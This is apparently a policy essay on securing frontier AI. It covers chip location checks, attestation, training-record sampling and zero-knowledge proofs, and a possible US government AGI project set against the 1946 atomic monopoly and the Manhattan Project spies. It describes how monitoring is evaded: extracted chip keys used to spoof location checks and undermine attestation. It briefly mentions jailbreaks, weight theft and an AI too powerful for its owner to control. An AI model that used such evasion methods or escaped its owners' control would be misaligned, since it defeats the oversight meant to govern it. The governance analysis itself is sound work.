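The simplest kind of monitoring is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built in at the factory, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. The check reveals the chip's rough location but not what it is computing.

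The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in China. It also cannot find a chip that never connects to the network, although a chip that stops responding is a reason to send an inspector. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill allowed "periodic" audits, which might give a buyer time to prepare. Surprise visits would need far less access. If 1 percent of a large shipment had gone missing, checking 300 chips at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

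Attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software as the SL5 standard requires, goes further. It could let a data centre show that it was only running finished models, without revealing the questions or answers. Nvidia has sold chips with this feature since 2023, but designed it to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company. In compute monitoring, the chip's owner may be the dishonest party, and has physical access to the chip for as long as necessary. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from server processors, and showed that an attacker could use the keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia chips as well.

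The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 how inspectors might verify training runs. Chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each fingerprint belonged to a run it had declared. The developer could do this in a secure facility where inspectors could see the result but not take the weights. Nobody has tried the scheme on a frontier model.

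Cryptographic proofs would reveal the least information. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs, so a developer could in principle prove that a model had followed an agreed training method while keeping the model secret. Generating these proofs takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2024, researchers needed almost 15 minutes to generate a proof for one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Another team took about as long to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Training even that model would take a great many steps, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

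| Method | What it discloses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Rough position of a chip | Usable now, if buyers keep the software running |
| Attestation | Which software a chip is running | On sale, but weak against an owner who attacks the chip |
| Sampling of training records | That sampled work matches declared runs | Designed, not tried at frontier scale |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a calculation followed agreed rules | Far too slow for large models |

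Customers also have to trust that a check does only what its makers claim. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips contained backdoors that allowed tracking or remote shutdown, and the company denied that they did. A buyer in Brazil or Malaysia may have similar doubts about software that reports to American auditors. Nvidia could reduce these doubts by letting outsiders inspect the code and separating the location signal from data about what the chips are doing. If the Chip Security Act passes as planned, the Commerce Department will decide which mechanisms are good enough, and it could accept a buyer's written declaration, which needs no new technology but proves very little.

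## A government-run AGI project

The most far-reaching security-state measure would put the most capable models in government hands, whereas compute monitoring and customer checks would leave them in private hands. The government could either build AGI itself or take over the companies trying to build it. The United States has done something like this once before, when it claimed ownership of nearly everything to do with atomic energy in 1946. It took 18 years to give up most of that ownership.

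### The atomic monopoly

The Army owned the plants of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and hired companies such as Du Pont to run them. In August 1946 the U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, moved the programme to the AEC, a new civilian agency, and turned a wartime arrangement into a legal monopoly:

- The AEC owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and paid compensation to anyone who already had some.
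- Only the AEC could own a plant big enough to make material for a bomb. Contractors could operate one, under frequent inspection.
- Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for nuclear weapons, and inventors had 60 days to report one.
- Contractors could not let anyone see secret atomic data until the FBI had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". Congress used the same words in the 1974 amendment that alarmed Ayres.
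- A person who passed on secret data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty, if the jury recommended it.

Congress also gave the AEC several overseers. The President chose its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, military officers could take disputes to the President through the secretaries of their services, and the AEC had to keep a joint committee of both houses fully and currently informed.

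The nuclear monopoly was cheap to create because the government had already paid for the plants, but private investors paid for today's AI companies. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops AI, at nearly $4 trillion in June 2026. The Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes, so buying all three would cost more than half of what the federal government spends in a year.

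The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the act. Congress had also stopped the sharing of atomic information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952. By 1954, American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share the civilian technology with friendly countries. A new Atomic Energy Act that year let private firms own reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel until August 1964, according to the legal notes on CustomsMobile.

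### Secret from birth

The monopoly on information has lasted much longer. The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Arvin Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, that someone could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

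An early draft of the law would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only technical information. Congress dropped the distinction because nobody could clearly separate the two. The same problem would arise with AI. A method that makes training cheaper helps a company that reads medical scans as much as one that builds cyberweapons.

For three decades, the AEC and its successors mostly got cooperation by asking for it. In 1950, after the AEC objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on uranium enrichment at the agency's request.

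In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and refused to withhold it. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to block publication in advance, a prior restraint that American courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

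The judge decided that the hydrogen bomb was different and granted a preliminary injunction, which held for about six months, until another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court ever ruled on whether the Restricted Data rules can bind a private citizen who works out the information without access to secrets. A House committee examined the issue in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), but the Restricted Data category still exists.

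In practice, the case failed to protect the secret, because an injunction could stop one magazine but not everyone else who had read the same public sources. Yet no country or group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. A builder would still need an atomic bomb to set it off, and the plutonium or enriched uranium for that was very hard to get. Most of the protection that people credited to secrecy came from controlling those materials.

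### Would a similar law for AI research survive?

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher considered how American courts would treat a law that classified AI research the way nuclear research is classified. Both think such a law would be sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. This makes their doubts about the law's legality more persuasive than an opponent's would be.

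They conclude that a president could not do this alone. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act would not be enough, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies rather than to restrict who may have them.

The constitutional protection of free speech is the bigger obstacle, and how much it limits the government depends on what the government wants to keep secret. Mark and Scher expect courts not to treat model weights as speech, because weights are instructions to a machine and engineers don't discuss them number by number. Training algorithms are different because people write, read and argue about them. Mark and Scher draw on a 1990s case in which a court protected a researcher's encryption code, though that ruling does not bind other courts.

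A law that made AI research secret from birth would therefore be a prior restraint, and the government would have to pass the test from the Pentagon Papers case. In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that there was not yet evidence of destruction by AI comparable to the evidence about the bomb. The government could now cite the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. But a break-in at one company is far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb, and a judge would still want to know how a particular research paper would lead to a disaster.

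Courts would probably uphold a ban on releasing the weights of a demonstrably dangerous model, but not a general secrecy rule for AI research. A narrow secrecy rule, for example on methods of training models to design pathogens, would have a better chance.

A government AGI project could restrict what its own staff publish without such a law. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. A state project could require the same agreement from everyone it hired, but this would not bind a university group that found the same technique independently.

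### Three proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a chapter called "The Project", he argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think the government would necessarily seize the companies. Laboratories and cloud providers might instead join a venture under government direction, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site.

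Aschenbrenner was unusually specific about security. Staff would need clearances and accept regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. They would all work in rooms approved for classified material. Data centres would have no outside connections and would be guarded as heavily as the most secure military bases. Several people would have to approve before anyone ran code, and the NSA or a similar body would keep trying to break in to test the defences. Many of these controls resemble those in the SL5 standard, but Aschenbrenner asks much more of the staff.

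In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. It called for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. Unlike the Manhattan Project itself, the recommendation contained no security rules for staff, sites or communications.

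By contrast, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, concentrated on what would go wrong if the government tried to run an AGI project. The brothers described an attack costing about $20,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for months, and they warned about the industry's reliance on Chinese components. They wanted designers to plan for sabotage and electronic eavesdropping from the start, because existing sites are hard to fix. They also worried that Beijing could put pressure on some researchers, and that whoever ran the project might gain power that nobody else could check.

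Aschenbrenner's proposal depends most on watching people. The measures the Harris brothers propose for buildings and components would protect a private data centre just as well as a public one.

### Where matters stand

The United States has no publicly known government-run AGI project. The closest thing in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy and biology. It requires the resulting platform to meet federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and suppliers. But the government is mostly using AI rather than building it, and relies on companies for the models. By December 2025 the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including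 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is separate from the Justice Department's similarly named task force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the new force will not be an AI research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If that period began with the announcement, the report would be due in early February 2027.

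The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The charter directs them to review how companies report breaches and to recommend better federal responses "under existing authorities", so the force does not look like preparation for a takeover.

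The choice of leader is more informative. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), and he runs the country's intelligence agencies. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If he recommends a bigger government role, it will probably be to win the AI race.

Industry leaders had been talking about nationalisation for months. Around the start of March, just after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had long felt that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though this did not seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism. Alex Karp, head of Palantir, a data company that works for the military, warned that an industry which destroyed office jobs and also refused to help the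 armed forces would end up nationalised. Asked whether OpenAI's contracts would force it to hand over an AGI, its head of national security partnerships said no, because "we control which models we deploy" (reposted by SoylentNews).

Both men had a stake in the issue. Palantir profits when other companies work closely with the Pentagon. Altman was defending OpenAI's dealings with the military, and he then called for a close partnership with government, which would leave him in charge of OpenAI.

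### Owning shares

Politicians have mostly discussed public stakes in AI companies rather than a government-run project. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund that would have votes and board seats. According to Mike Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public stakes, and officials held early talks with companies about them. The government already owns about a tenth of the chip maker Intel.

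S. Yash Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually happens gradually, through shares, subsidies, procurement and national-security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. This is a fair description of the government's growing influence, but it combines the aim of securing AI with that of giving the public a stake in it. Sanders wants the public to share the profits and have a say. Dividends and board seats would not make a model harder to steal, and a fund that depended on AI profits might even oppose the strictest security because it would cut off paying customers.

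Other writers argue for government ownership because they consider AI dangerous. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer replies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people make the same demand during every major technological revolution. He is right about the pattern, but that does not settle the question, because the United States put atomic weapons under government control and few people now regret it.

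### Why one project might be safer

Supporters of a single project make three main arguments. The first is that only a state can stop another state. A company cannot read intercepted messages, threaten a foreign government or post soldiers at the gate, and the SL5 standard expresses doubt that private vetting can catch a professional spy.

Another argument for a single government project is that it would have no domestic rival. Several companies now race to release better models, and each has a reason to shorten its safety tests in case a competitor gets ahead. A single project could also pool the country's chips, which might widen the country's lead over China enough to let the project slow down at a dangerous moment.

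The last argument is about legitimacy. Aschenbrenner thought it would be worse for a company's chief executive to command superintelligence than for a president, who at least has to deal with courts, Congress and elections.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were unsure whether centralising would be good or bad, but leaned towards bad. They agreed that one project would reduce racing among Western companies, but thought it might intensify the race with China. They also found the effect on security hard to predict, because a single project would be easier to defend but would attract more attacks.

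A simple calculation can separate the benefit of merging laboratories from the benefit of protecting them better. Suppose a spy agency makes one serious attempt a year on each of three laboratories, with a one in five chance of stealing a leading model each time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If the laboratories merged and the agency still made only one attempt, the risk would fall to 20 percent. But the agency would probably aim all three attempts at the merged project, returning the risk to 49 percent. If government help instead cut the chance of success per attempt to one in 20, the yearly risk would fall to about 14 percent, whether the three attempts targeted one site or three.

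With these invented numbers, all of the gain comes from the protection. Merging would still save money, because experienced guards and investigators are scarce and would have fewer places to cover. But a thief who reached the merged project would find everyone's best ideas in one place.

### What a single project would put at risk

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection was concentration of power. Today several companies have comparable models, and a customer or agency that dislikes one can use another. If the only frontier model belonged to the executive branch, whoever controlled the project would have an advantage over Congress, the courts and political opponents. Atomic weapons never posed this problem to the same degree, because a president cannot use them to investigate critics or write propaganda. A capable enough AI could do both without the officials who might refuse.

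A government-run project would remove a private developer's ability to refuse government demands. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to drop its two limits because it was private and had other customers. In a state project, an employee would have to disobey orders about classified work to do the same. Journalists and outside researchers would also learn less, which can leave safety problems uncorrected, as it did at secret weapons plants.

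In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examined the race with foreign rivals. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a rational state would do almost anything to stop a rival from getting it. Katzke and Futerman argued that if both assumptions are true, China would have reason to sabotage or attack an American crash programme before it succeeded. They added that a system powerful enough to defeat another great power may also be too powerful for its owner to control.

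Katzke and Futerman described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that neither raced, and races only for fear that the other will. Reliable information about the rival can then stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back. Which description is right depends partly on how officials see the risk of losing control, and Clayton's remark about being first suggests that they may not see it as Katzke and Futerman do. A secret project would also make reassurance harder, because rivals could not inspect it.

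A state project might also be slow, although the Manhattan Project produced a bomb three years after the Army took over in June 1942. Even so, Quist records that its strict compartmentalisation significantly delayed the work at least once. Its scientists also included people whom today's rules would keep out. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was legally an enemy alien until seven weeks before it ran. An AGI project that required clearances would have to do without such people.

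### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is the natural test of whether state control keeps secrets, since it had much of what Aschenbrenner asks for. Its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos was a fenced town on a remote plateau in New Mexico. Army censors read the residents' letters, which all went through one post office box in Santa Fe. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, insisted on compartmentalizing information. Quist calls the project one of the best-kept secrets of the war. Even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

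Soviet intelligence had known about the bomb work for years. At least four people inside the project spied for Moscow:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Britain had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on its word.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist, approached the Soviets himself at the age of 19. Nobody ever prosecuted him.
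- David Greenglass, an American machinist, gave sketches to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.
- George Koval, born in Iowa, had access to plants in Tennessee and Ohio as a radiation safety officer. His role became widely known only in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death.

Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were American citizens, and most of the four acted out of conviction, so checks on nationality and debts would have missed most of them. Army agents spent much of the war following Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but nobody has shown that he gave the Soviets anything.

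Groves had also allowed an exception to his own rule after Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists inside Los Alamos had to discuss their problems freely. The laboratory held regular meetings where they could do so. This openness probably helped them finish the bomb in time, but it also gave Fuchs and Hall a much wider view of the design than their own jobs required.

The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets only a year or two, because their physicists were able and a uranium shortage would have held them back anyway. Spies stole ideas from the Manhattan Project but, as far as anyone knows, never took enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. An AI laboratory would likely also protect its weights but lose its methods to spies, because weights are easier to guard.

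The best evidence that keeping an idea secret can hurt an enemy comes from before the Army was involved. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including one with measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist says only that their programme might have gone differently had they seen the paper. But the government had declined to impose controls, and the secrecy worked because a few dozen people understood the danger and trusted one another.

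### What state ownership would add

State agencies have also lost secrets that resemble model weights more closely than a bomb design does, because they were files that became dangerous as soon as somebody copied them. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools obtained from the NSA, and other attackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. A CIA programmer leaked much of the agency's own collection of hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which published it in 2017. Both agencies had the vetting, secrecy and legal powers that a private company lacks.

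The table compares a state project with a private company that has to meet government security standards and gets government help.

| Protection | Regulated private company | State-owned project |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of people who can copy weights | Yes, if agencies clear them as they clear contractors | Yes |
| Classified warnings about spies | Yes, through a few cleared staff | Yes |
| Military protection of sites | Possible by agreement | Yes |
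| No outside customers or connections | Only if somebody replaces the lost income | Yes, at public expense |
| Secrecy of employees' ideas | By contract, with some help from trade-secret law | By clearance agreements and criminal law |
| Secrecy of ideas found elsewhere | No | No, without a new law |

The biggest difference, in the fourth row, is that a company will resist giving up its outside customers, whereas a government that owns the project can decide to bear the cost. But a government could also pay a private company to keep one model offline, as it already pays contractors to run classified work alongside their ordinary business. In the terms of the plutonium debate, government ownership is then a convenient way to get the strictest security, but not technically necessary.

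The strongest reason for government ownership would be a model so dangerous that nobody should be allowed to sell it. The atomic bomb was that dangerous, and few people supported a private market in it. Hundreds of millions of people use today's models for ordinary purposes, so this reason does not apply to them. A state project might make sense for a narrow system, such as one that designs weapons, and would not require taking over the companies that make chatbots.

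### If the government takes control anyway

The government may lock down frontier AI even without a good argument for doing so. Anton Leicht predicts in *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, that it will, whether or not critics like it. He expects intelligence officials to ask whether someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whether a rival can copy a model by querying it, and whether somebody will find a jailbreak or steal the weights. Companies can honestly answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time. Leicht thinks no security official or frightened politician will accept that answer for long.

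He also thinks the government has the means to take control. AI depends on a few large data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill, so it is much easier to control than encryption software, which spread in the 1990s despite American export rules. Once in control, the government could use the best models to watch chips and find anyone trying to catch up, and the lockdown might become permanent.

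Leicht's forecast is plausible, but the June export order is evidence against part of it. Officials lifted the order after Anthropic offered better but still imperfect safeguards, the kind of answer Leicht expects them to reject. He notes that they accepted this kind of safety approach for Fable 5 after difficult negotiations, but argues that it cannot work for models that anyone can download and retrain. He is right about that, which suggests that the pressure will fall on open-weight models before it reaches the companies.

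Leicht expects a lockdown in any case, so he wants to divide its powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the President and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. But power is already concentrating in the intelligence agencies. The NSA director decides which models need review, the director of national intelligence leads the new Force, and the civilian testing centre has stopped publishing.

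The 1946 act is a better model for dividing power than for keeping secrets. Congress put civilians in charge of the bomb, required the Senate to approve them, and gave its own joint committee a right to know what they were doing. But the committee became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters and seldom asked hard questions about the industry's safety. Leicht's third division addresses that weakness, because outside bodies need not have a stake in the programme.

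The civilian commission came out of a public fight. The first bill to reach Congress after the war would have given the armed forces a much larger role, and Manhattan Project scientists travelled to Washington to campaign against it. They could campaign because the bomb was no longer a secret, the war was over and many of them had gone back to their universities. Researchers in a classified AGI project would have none of those advantages if they wanted to object during the work.
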